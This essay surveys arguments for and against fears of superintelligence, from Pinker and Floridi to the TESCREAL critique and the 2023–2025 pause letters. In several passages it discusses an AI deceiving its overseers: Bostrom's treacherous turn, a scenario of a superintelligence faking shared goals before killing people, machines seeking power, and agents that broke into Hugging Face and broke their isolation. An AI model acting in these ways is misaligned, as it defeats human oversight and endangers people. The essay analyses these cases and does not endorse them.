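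The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view. In September 2026, he wrote that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes this in an open letter to him and replies with a mock-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues on whether machines could ever be larger than humans. They pointed out that size is not one quantity either, because a snake can be longer than a person but not as tall. Yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Words like "bigger" and "smarter" are unclear when two things are close or when each exceeds the other in some ways, but they are clear when one thing exceeds the other in every way that matters.

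This answers the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If one mind does better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, so the comparison doesn't require a single scale. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to be better at everything, because one that greatly outdid people at planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research would be dangerous even if squirrels were better at remembering where they had buried nuts. Chalmers also anticipated this objection. His argument works with any ability that helps a machine build successors with more of that ability, provided that other important abilities improve along with it.

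As evidence that abilities improve together, Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one underlying factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in language models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. This is good evidence that models which improve at one thing tend to improve at others, but they may do so only because developers make the whole model bigger and train it on more of everything. That would be enough for Alexander's forecast as long as developers keep doing this, but it would not show that intelligence is a single thing inside the model.

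Kelly's second objection, which the cruise ship example does not address, was to "thinkism", his word for the belief that thinking alone solves problems. Like Max More in 1998, he pointed out that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments, and Pinker agrees that it would need them. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest scenarios in biology, but a weaker one in mathematics or computer security, where a machine can check its ideas almost at once.

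### Floridi on distraction

Searle's review also covered *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". But he did not support Bostrom's argument either. In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), he described believers in the singularity and people who deny that machines could ever think as rival churches, and thought both were wasting everybody's time.

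Floridi accepted that true AI was logically possible but considered it utterly implausible. He argued that existing machines succeed because people rearrange the world to suit them. A dishwasher works because someone built a box around a simple mechanism, not because it washes up at a sink as a person does. On this account, machines could become far more useful without becoming more intelligent. Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face partly fit his description, since software is an environment made for computers, although nobody had arranged that environment to help them break in.

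His main complaint was that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from real problems, such as what digital technology does to privacy, work and the environment. The computer scientist Cal Newport combines the same two ideas in his title, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He blames the harm on the "eccentric way" in which a few companies pursue AI, and thinks ordinary progress could continue if they stopped.

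Some critics go further and suspect the companies of encouraging the fear. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He writes that it presents AI as the work of geniuses and too powerful for anyone else to understand, and that frightened journalists repeat this. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the heads of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

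The survey is strong evidence against the theory that companies invented the worry to sell products. It is much weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because experts in building today's systems have no track record of predicting extinctions. Ball could also say that academics have adopted the industry's view of its own work.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested whether worry about catastrophic risks crowds out other concerns. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read about catastrophic risks did not become less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and they remained more worried about those harms than about the catastrophic risks. This counts against Floridi's complaint as far as public opinion goes. The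 experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time or research money, which are more limited than worry.

### Ceglowski and Chiang on the believers

Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk in 2016 called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He had read Bostrom's book and thought that accepting each of its plausible premises led to an absurd conclusion. He therefore advised people to consider the believers as well as the premises. Believers, he said, expect an all-powerful being, hope for eternal life, and think that a few clever people must save the world. He suggested that if strangers in robes came to the door with the same message, most people would not feel obliged to refute them point by point.

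The comparison with religion is a weak argument against the truth of a belief, because a belief can resemble a religion and be correct. It is more useful as a reason for caution about long chains of reasoning. Prophets have often announced the end of the world and have so far been wrong, and intelligent people are good at finding arguments for what excites them. James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, had made a similar comparison in 2008, and Lanier had called his colleagues' beliefs a dogma in all but name. However, laboratories are spending billions of dollars to bring about what is predicted, which was not usually true of past prophecies.

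Ceglowski also argued against the premises, saying that intelligence does not automatically give anyone control over a less intelligent creature. Stephen Hawking, he said, would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier, despite his brilliance. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull the emus that were damaging farmers' wheat, and most of the emus escaped. These examples show that the less intelligent side can win a particular struggle. But humans have driven many species to extinction, often without trying to, and cats and emus have never been able to do the same to humans.

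Ceglowski also disputed the orthogonality thesis. He doubted that a mind complex enough to outwit humanity would have a goal as simple as making paperclips, since the complex minds we know of have complicated motives. They get bored, change their interests and waste time. But those minds all evolved, and people would build this one differently. His argument gives a reason to think the paperclip machine is an unlikely design, though a machine with complicated motives could also be dangerous if protecting people was not among them.

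Ted Chiang asked why technologists find such a machine so easy to imagine. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that companies already pursue growth and market share at any cost, without stopping to ask whether they should. He thought the people who run Silicon Valley's companies had described their own behaviour and called it artificial intelligence. His remedy is to regulate companies.

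Even if Chiang is right about where the fear comes from, it could still be justified. His comparison with corporations helps Bostrom against Searle, because a corporation has no consciousness of its own, yet people naturally say that it pursues profit, and it can do great harm in doing so. Corporations are less alarming than Bostrom's machine in one respect. A superintelligence might not depend on anyone, while corporations depend on employees who can refuse, customers who can leave and governments that can prosecute, all of them made up of people who need food and air.

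### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned many of these doubts into a forecast. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet. They expected AI to change the world, but over decades, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to reorganise their work around those products are separate stages. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until they redesigned their factories to use them.

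Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that Bostrom and others confused intelligence with power. Humans today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 50,000 years ago but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. People with AI tools would share in the tools' capabilities. They added that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. For example, chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, so they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than teams of trained people.

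Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the worry about runaway goals by arguing that a company would not hand important decisions to a system until it had worked reliably on smaller ones, so a machine that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maker would fail long before it controlled any factories. Such testing would catch a machine that misunderstands people, but might not catch one that behaves well only while it is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and reduce, while Bostrom's treacherous turn assumes that at some point developers can no longer do so.

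The Hugging Face break-in is awkward for this part of their case. The agents were still in a training environment, so the harm came before anyone had decided to trust them with anything important. Singal writes that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. Later events fit their case better. By the autumn, OpenAI had announced that it would withhold its latest model because of safety concerns, which is how one hopes people would treat a dangerous but normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves propose resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, because this would create single points of failure.

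### Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had dismissed fears of extinction since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Alexander was tired of it. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates reward showmanship. He apologised for any offence but repeated that most doom scenarios were "preposterous".

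Apart from his point about the single scale, Pinker's main conceptual argument is that people confuse intelligence with a desire for power because evolution happened to give humans both. In a passage excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he adds that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build one and put it in charge.

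Pinker is right that intelligence does not imply a love of power. Bostrom agrees, since under his orthogonality thesis intelligence does not imply any particular goal. Bostrom expects machines to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and Pinker would need to explain why a capable planner would overlook this. One can call the machine stupid and reserve "intelligent" for minds with sensible goals, but a machine that was merely very good at getting what it pursued would be just as dangerous.

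Pinker's remaining claim, that nobody would build such a thing, is a forecast. In a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) reports Alexander's reply that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended. It may generalise wrongly from its training or find a shortcut to its reward. Pinker is also reassured that machines need chips and electricity that people supply, but Alexander expects people to hand over control of these, in which case the machines would not need to seize it.

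Pinker and Alexander differ less about policy than the tone of the letters suggests. According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. So Pinker rejects the premise of a machine that exterminates humanity but, like many of the people he criticises, he objects to the means.

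### The forecasts and the machines of 2026

The sceptics' forecasts about AI's abilities have held up badly. In 2022, Pinker took part in an email exchange about whether language models would keep improving as they grew larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and the psychologist Gary Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had found that such models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems, and GPT-4 did. In his 2026 letter, he adds that an unreleased OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker has conceded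 that he underestimated what language models would be able to do, according to IT之家.

These results count heavily against anyone who expected progress to stop well short of expert human work, but not against Searle, who made no claim about what machines could not do. Alexander accepts that progress must level off eventually, but sees no argument for placing the limit just below human ability.

The evidence for rapid self-improvement is much weaker. Alexander himself explains the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-6 mainly by larger models and more training data, which companies paid for and human engineers organised. This kind of growth is expensive, but it can continue for a long time without the feedback that Good described. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error fell in proportion to the amount of computing raised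 to the power of about −0.05, which means that halving the error takes about a million times as much computing. Small reductions in error have gone with large gains in what models can do, so progress has been faster than this figure suggests. But a machine improving itself in the same way would first have to obtain the chips. It could escape this limit only by finding much better methods, and its progress would again depend on how quickly good ideas run out.

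Forecasts from Alexander's side have also been challenged. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence pretends to share human goals until it no longer needs people, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) pointed out in late November that the authors had named 2027 as the most likely year, and that it was six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because in the scenario machines overtake human researchers in 2027 but the killing happens in mid-2030, and the authors' median dates were later than 2027.

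Pinker makes a stronger case about the odds. Alexander has put the chance of extinction at one in five and, at another time, at one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, so the figures can only summarise how convincing someone finds the arguments. Pinker's confidence that the scenarios are preposterous is the same kind of judgement, though he attaches no number to it.

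## The TESCREAL critique and its replies

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres ask why so many rich and powerful people want to build a superintelligence at all, whereas Pinker, Searle and other sceptics ask whether anyone could build a dangerous one. Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models. Torres is the former insider who accuses many transhumanists of favouring human extinction. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, became the most cited attack on the movement from the left.

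The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians are transhumanists who place their main hopes in an intelligence explosion. Cosmists, in the modern version set out by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want posthumans to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists belong to a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and try to reason with fewer errors. Longtermists think people should give great weight to the far future, because far more people may live then than live now. In Truthdig's 2023 conversation *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym began as a way to save space, because the same names kept turning up in one movement after another.

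Gebru and Torres make at least five claims:

1. The seven ideologies form a single bundle.
2. They descend from the eugenics movement in Britain and America.
3. They drive the race to build AGI.
4. Promises of utopia and warnings of extinction serve the same interests.
5. Nobody can test a system for safety if it has no defined use, so people should build narrower systems instead.

A person can accept some of these and reject the others, and most of the replies deal with only one or two.

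### Do the seven belong together?

Torres's main example of the overlap is Nick Bostrom, who was involved in the extropian movement and the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru adds that members of the different groups go to the same conferences. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, lists four things that Gebru and Torres think the ideologies share: a common history with overlapping membership, a quasi-religious expectation of paradise or doom, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry.

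Bostrom's example shows that one person can belong to most of these movements, but not that members of one usually belong to the others. Suppose each movement has 1,000 members and the same 50 people lead all seven. Anyone who studied only the leaders would find complete overlap, yet the other 95 per cent of each movement's members could belong to none of the other six.

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan, accepts part of the claim. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are to blame for deaths among the sick and hungry. Brennan points out that they can only have this quarrel because they agree on so much else. Both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise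 find American Republicans and Democrats rather similar, since both believe in elections. Brennan thinks the label can be useful to an outsider who has stumbled on this argument.

Brennan complains that Torres assumes everyone in a conversation believes its premises. An effective altruist may believe that AI is dangerous but have no interest in becoming posthuman. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that critics of AGI such as Gebru and Torres risk portraying their target as more uniform than it is.

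Gebru seems to grant some of this. She said in the Truthdig conversation that the later movements in the acronym do not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists looked very much like transhumanists to her. She found in all seven a wish to maximise some quantity, such as happiness. This is a fairly weak link, and it describes the extropians poorly, since they trusted markets partly because they doubted that anyone could calculate what was best for everyone. The groups do share leaders, funders and several large assumptions, but membership in one is a poor guide to what a person thinks about superintelligence.

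### What the history of eugenics can show

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Governments pursued it by force. California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which offered a way to alter people directly instead of over many generations. Supporters of this wave wanted individuals to make the choice. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the TESCREAL bundle and places it in the second wave, but says that first-wave eugenicists developed it. Julian Huxley, for example, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after his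 essay on transhumanism.

If Max More's account of the origin of the word "transhumanism" is right, the line from Huxley to the modern movement is less direct. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also does not depend on improving human beings. Gebru found a closer connection between transhumanism and AGI in the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007. She concluded from his writings that he wanted AGI to create posthumans, and said she was surprised at how direct the link was. His writings are good evidence of his own motives, but other people have wanted AGI for other reasons.

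Even if the TESCREAL ideas descended directly from eugenics, that would not settle whether they are any good. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list kept by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton and his successors developed some of the standard methods of statistics while trying to show how talent runs in families. Researchers now use those methods to find out whether an algorithm treats Black patients unfairly, and nobody thinks the methods' origin makes the results worthless.

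A doctrine's ancestry does count against it in some circumstances. One is when people believe it mainly because they trust its founders. If the founders wanted a particular answer, that is a reason to recheck the evidence. Another is when the doctrine still has its ancestor's faults. Applying this test requires identifying what was wrong with eugenics. Governments used force, eugenicists regarded whole groups of people as worth less than others, and much of their science was false.

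Transhumanists reject the use of force, but Torres thinks that even freely chosen enhancement would restrict people's freedom in practice. This could happen if most parents bought better memories for their children. Employers might come to expect better memories, and other parents would feel they had to buy them too. This objection is about enhancing people and gives no reason for or against building a superintelligence.

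There is more evidence that contempt for some groups survived. According to Globaia, leading figures on the Extropians list ranked races by intelligence in 1996, and some members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist message he had sent to the list. Torres says several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system under which candidates would lose points for an IQ of 100 and could gain them only for an IQ above 120. These examples cannot show how common the attitude is, but some are recent and several involve prominent people.

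They matter most when people discuss who the future is for. Someone who ranks human beings by intelligence will find it natural to put a superintelligent machine above all of them, which is close to what Persico objected to in the case for succession. Such a person may also speak of saving humanity while thinking of only part of it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) develops this point from the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter and concludes that the promised utopia does not really include Black and marginalised people. None of this bears on whether an intelligence explosion is possible or whether people could control the result, since someone with racist views can still be right about what a machine will do.

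*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own talk of secular religion to twentieth-century disputes about Christian beliefs in a coming kingdom of God. That history may be accurate, but it doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, just as Huxley's career doesn't refute Bostrom.

### A futurism of the left

James Hughes, who had argued for a democratic transhumanism twenty years earlier, also objected to the acronym. He and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". On the left-wing podcast Bungacast, in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discussed what is wrong with the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what an alternative might look like.

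The comparison with conspiracy theories is aimed at the first claim. Conspiracy theorists collect meetings, friendships and payments, and infer a common plan from them. Gebru and Torres collect such links too, but they also quote what people have published under their own names, and their argument does not require a secret plan. So the comparison is fair only where Gebru and Torres use a link instead of evidence about what someone believes.

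A better objection, mainly to the second claim, is that left-wing futurists have also had radical hopes for technology, not just eugenicists and billionaires. In 1929 the communist physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people with mechanical bodies living in space. Huxley, though a eugenicist, co-wrote a book in 1935 attacking Nazi ideas about race. If later supporters of an idea inherited the politics of its first supporters, transhumanists would have inherited several incompatible kinds of politics.

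Hughes and Gebru could agree about who controls the race to AGI. A left-wing futurist can accept that a few rich men have far too much power over the technology and conclude that the public should take it over. Gebru and Torres would prefer that nobody try to build AGI, whoever owns it. The defence therefore does not answer their claims about the AGI race and about testing.

### Who drives the race

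The evidence for the third claim is largely about funding, which Globaia's digest lists. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, approached Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit and got his backing. Musk and the programmer Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from companies belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

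These payments show that believers helped to start the leading companies when few others took AGI seriously. Gebru recalls that ten years before the conversation such people were on the fringe of AI research, and that many in the field laughed at Musk's warnings. Musk's testimony that he co-founded OpenAI because of his quarrel with Larry Page also supports her. This history is especially awkward for Yudkowsky, because his institute ran the summit that helped DeepMind find funding.

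The pursuit of profit may be what keeps the AGI race going. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which reportedly reached $10 billion in 2023, was more than 300 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant, and a company can invest that much for profit without any wish to become posthuman. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a more commercial history, in which companies like OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would surpass human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing.

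Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI hold none of the seven views, so finding such people does not refute their argument. A more useful question is whether the work would have continued if everyone who did hold those views had resigned. In 2010 it might nearly have stopped, but by 2023 competition for customers and military advantage would probably have kept it going, much as Vinge predicted when he argued that bans would fail.

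Gebru says that longtermism flatters billionaires because it holds that they should save the species with their intellect and money, when they might otherwise have to give the money away or deal with racial discrimination in their factories. This is plausible, but it also creates a difficulty for her. If billionaires adopt the ideology because it suits their interests, then those interests may be driving the race, and the ideology may mostly help them feel good about it.

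### Utopia and extinction

Gebru and Torres argue that the promised paradise and the feared apocalypse support the same conclusion. Whether a company says that AGI will cure diseases or that it might kill everyone, it seems vital that the right people build it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds the same sense of duty in OpenAI, which wants AGI to amplify humanity while avoiding "massive risks", and in Andreessen, who calls deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder".

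Talk of extinction can also draw attention away from harm that has already happened. Globaia gives the example of Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Gebru and Torres argue that a company can avoid questions about such harm by calling itself an AI safety organisation. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on public concern do not settle this, because they did not study whether companies escape scrutiny.

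Musk is Gebru's main example of someone who uses both kinds of talk. She says that he warns of an apocalypse whenever he loses control of a company trying to build AGI, and that he announced his own company, xAI, the day after signing a 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Globaia's digest puts the gap at three months, which is still shorter than the proposed pause.

The claim fits Yudkowsky much less well. The measures he wants from governments would end the project that the leading AI companies were founded to pursue. A warning can serve a company that presents itself as the careful builder, but it hardly does so when the person giving it wants to shut that company down. Torres has also written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, and nobody thinks the purpose of that warning was to help OpenAI.

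A better version of the claim, which does not depend on anyone's interests, is that people who warn of a disaster may hasten it even though they want to prevent it. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of an apocalypse has made people keener to be the first to build AGI instead of stopping them from trying. This is roughly what happened with OpenAI, which Musk helped to found partly because he did not trust Google, and then with Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI.

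Torres also worries that longtermists might sacrifice living people for the sake of future ones. Bostrom has estimated that 10⁵⁸ digital people could live in the part of the universe humans could reach. Lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the present population. People who simply compare totals could use this reasoning to justify almost any crime. Torres left the movement partly because of reading about utopian movements that had turned violent, and noticing that many had combined a vision of paradise with a readiness to let the ends justify the means.

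Brennan replies that philosophers generally regard such results as paradoxes to avoid, and that hardly anyone acts on them. People who work on AI risk mostly think the danger is large and close. If the chance of extinction is one in ten, the expected loss is 800 million people alive today, and one can care about that without being a longtermist. Brennan adds that climate policy also asks people to make sacrifices for those not yet born. On this view, the real disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, which seems right for most of the people concerned.

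Torres did not invent the extreme view. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2019 that people comparing actions could often ignore the effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Some critics also connect the theory with Bankman-Fried's conduct. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris traces Bankman-Fried's philosophy to consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. One fraud cannot show how often the theory leads people astray, but it does show that the danger Torres describes exists outside thought experiments.

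### Can anyone test a machine that does everything?

The fifth claim comes from engineering. Gebru used to design circuits, and she told The Markup that this experience inspired *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper she co-wrote. It proposes that every collection of training data come with a description of its contents and how people should use it, like the datasheets manufacturers already supply for electronic components. The argument against AGI applies similar thinking to whole systems.

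1. Engineers test a system by comparing what it does with what they want it to do, under the conditions in which people will use it.
2. The makers of an AGI want it to do any task under any conditions.
3. No set of tests can cover every task and condition.
4. So nobody can show that an AGI is safe, and people should build systems with defined uses.

An app that recognises a crop disease from photographs of leaves is easy to test. A farmer can photograph a thousand plants, have an expert examine them, and count the app's mistakes. Gebru and Torres contrast such an app with Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including antisemitic material, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

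The third step is hard to deny. If an AI agent can take any of 100 actions at each point and a job takes ten actions, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A laboratory that tested a million every second would need about three million years to test them all.

But testers do not usually try everything. They can sample the jobs that people actually give the system, and they can check for particular dangers, such as whether it will explain how to make nerve gas, without knowing all its uses. OpenAI required the agents that broke into Hugging Face to stay isolated from each other, and they failed to do so. A general system can therefore have a specification, at least of what it must not do, but somebody has to think of everything that belongs in it.

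People already live with this problem. No employer tests a new accountant in every possible situation, and ordinary computers have no defined use either. This is tolerable because one accountant can do only limited damage. With a superintelligence, a single failure that nobody thought to test for might kill everyone, so Gebru and Torres's argument becomes stronger as the machine becomes more powerful. Oddly, this brings them close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom's treacherous turn gives a different reason for the same conclusion, since a machine that detects that it is being watched could pass even a perfect set of tests.

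None of the four steps involves eugenics, longtermism or billionaires, so the argument would be just as strong if Galton had never lived. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* also opposes the goal, and much of its case is that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while Goertzel and his co-editor required it to have thoughts, worries and feelings of its own, so a machine could meet the first definition but not the second.

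The genealogy, by contrast, is meant to explain why people persist with a project that cannot be made safe. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres did not want to attribute the push for AGI to misguided optimism, so they asked which ideologies lay behind it. Here they assume that the project is a mistake, which the testing argument has to establish. Readers put off by the discussion of eugenics may therefore dismiss the testing argument, the strongest part of the paper, along with the genealogy that depends on it.

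### Stopping it and hurrying it

Gebru and Torres sort people by their assumptions. If one sorts them by what they want to happen, the groups look quite different.

| | View of superintelligence | What they want | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | AI will be the most beneficial invention in history | Faster development | Delay costs lives |
| Yudkowsky | It would wipe out humanity if built with present methods | An indefinite halt | Nobody knows how to align it |
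| Gebru | Companies use it as hype | Narrow systems, and rules on data and labour | Companies are harming people now |
| Torres | The hope for it belongs to a dangerous ideology | A moratorium, perhaps a permanent one | Advanced technology is likelier to destroy humanity than to save it |

Torres and Yudkowsky are on opposite sides of the TESCREAL debate but want much the same thing in the short run. Even *Robots Are Racist*, a hostile article in Pirate Wires, noted that Gebru ostensibly wanted the same moratorium as Yudkowsky when she criticised the 2023 letter. But her own response to the letter instead asked that companies prove they had not used stolen data, obtain people's consent first, and stop exploiting workers.

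Torres groups accelerationists with doomers on the grounds that they share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That difference may be small to a historian of ideas, but it is most of what a government has to consider when deciding whether to allow a superintelligence. DAIR's reading list includes a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants strict safety rules for AI, as a "TESCREAL donation". Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports that Andreessen, who opposes such rules, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. Because the label covers both the institute and Andreessen, it doesn't help anyone decide whether to support the rules.

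The TESCREAL critique can also give people a reason to dismiss research on alignment. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some researchers in AI ethics argue that the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of that research. That would follow only if the research depended on the ideologies, but someone who rejects all seven can still want to know whether a machine will do as its users ask.

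Brennan makes the opposite mistake in the last part of the reply to Torres. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation and giving up economic growth. Brennan answers that only half of all children used to reach 15, that 96 per cent do now, and that premature babies and many disabled people would die without technology. This is a strong objection to Torres's remedy, if Torres means it literally, but it does not answer any of the five claims, and the paper itself recommends building useful tools. Brennan also asks how anyone could enforce Torres's moratorium on AI without threatening military force, which Torres criticises Yudkowsky for supporting. Trade sanctions or control over the supply of chips might be enough, but anyone who wants a worldwide halt has to explain how to enforce it.

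### Becker and Durán

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space are bad science as well as bad ethics. He disputes the premise of these plans, which Gebru and Torres mostly do not do. Part of his argument is that exponential growth always ends. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, people would need the entire output of the Sun in a little over a thousand years. This is a good answer to promises of endless growth, but it does not rule out a dangerous machine within the next few decades.

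Gil Durán, a journalist and former political adviser, is more concerned with government. In *The Nerd Reich* (2026), he attacks wealthy technologists who he thinks want to escape or replace democracy. Others have stretched the TESCREAL label to cover such politics. In It's Her Factory's *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, a philosopher describes TESCREAL as the analytic branch of neoreaction, a movement of writers who reject democracy and equality.

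That description may suit some of the billionaires on Gebru and Torres's list, but not a democrat like Hughes. It is also a strange description of Yudkowsky, who wants governments to sign a treaty against building superintelligence and to enforce it against the richest companies in the world.

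## Calls to pause or prohibit superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had been warning about badly designed superintelligence for some twenty years before the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014, first turned the warning into a mass petition in March 2023. The petition, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), cites Bostrom's book and an article on language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote, although she criticised the letter. Nate Soares, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, signed the petition. One of its questions is whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a future Hans Moravec had looked forward to.

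Fortune (2023) reported that the open letter had more than 1,100 signers at its launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by early May there were 27,565. The organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had maliciously added false names, and that the real signers did not all agree with every point. People who sign such a letter may have quite different reasons for accepting its wording.

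### Three letters

The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key companies, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not explain how to measure a system's power, or what should happen if the six months ended before the rules were ready.

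The companies did not pause. The letter had pointed out that society had stopped other dangerous work, such as human cloning, but companies and armies never stood to gain nearly as much from cloning people as from AI.

The institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". Laboratories could keep training more powerful models as long as they did not build a superintelligence. The prohibition has no fixed term, and the statement does not require anyone to lift it once both conditions are met. It can therefore be signed both by people who want superintelligence as soon as it is safe and by people who never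 want it.

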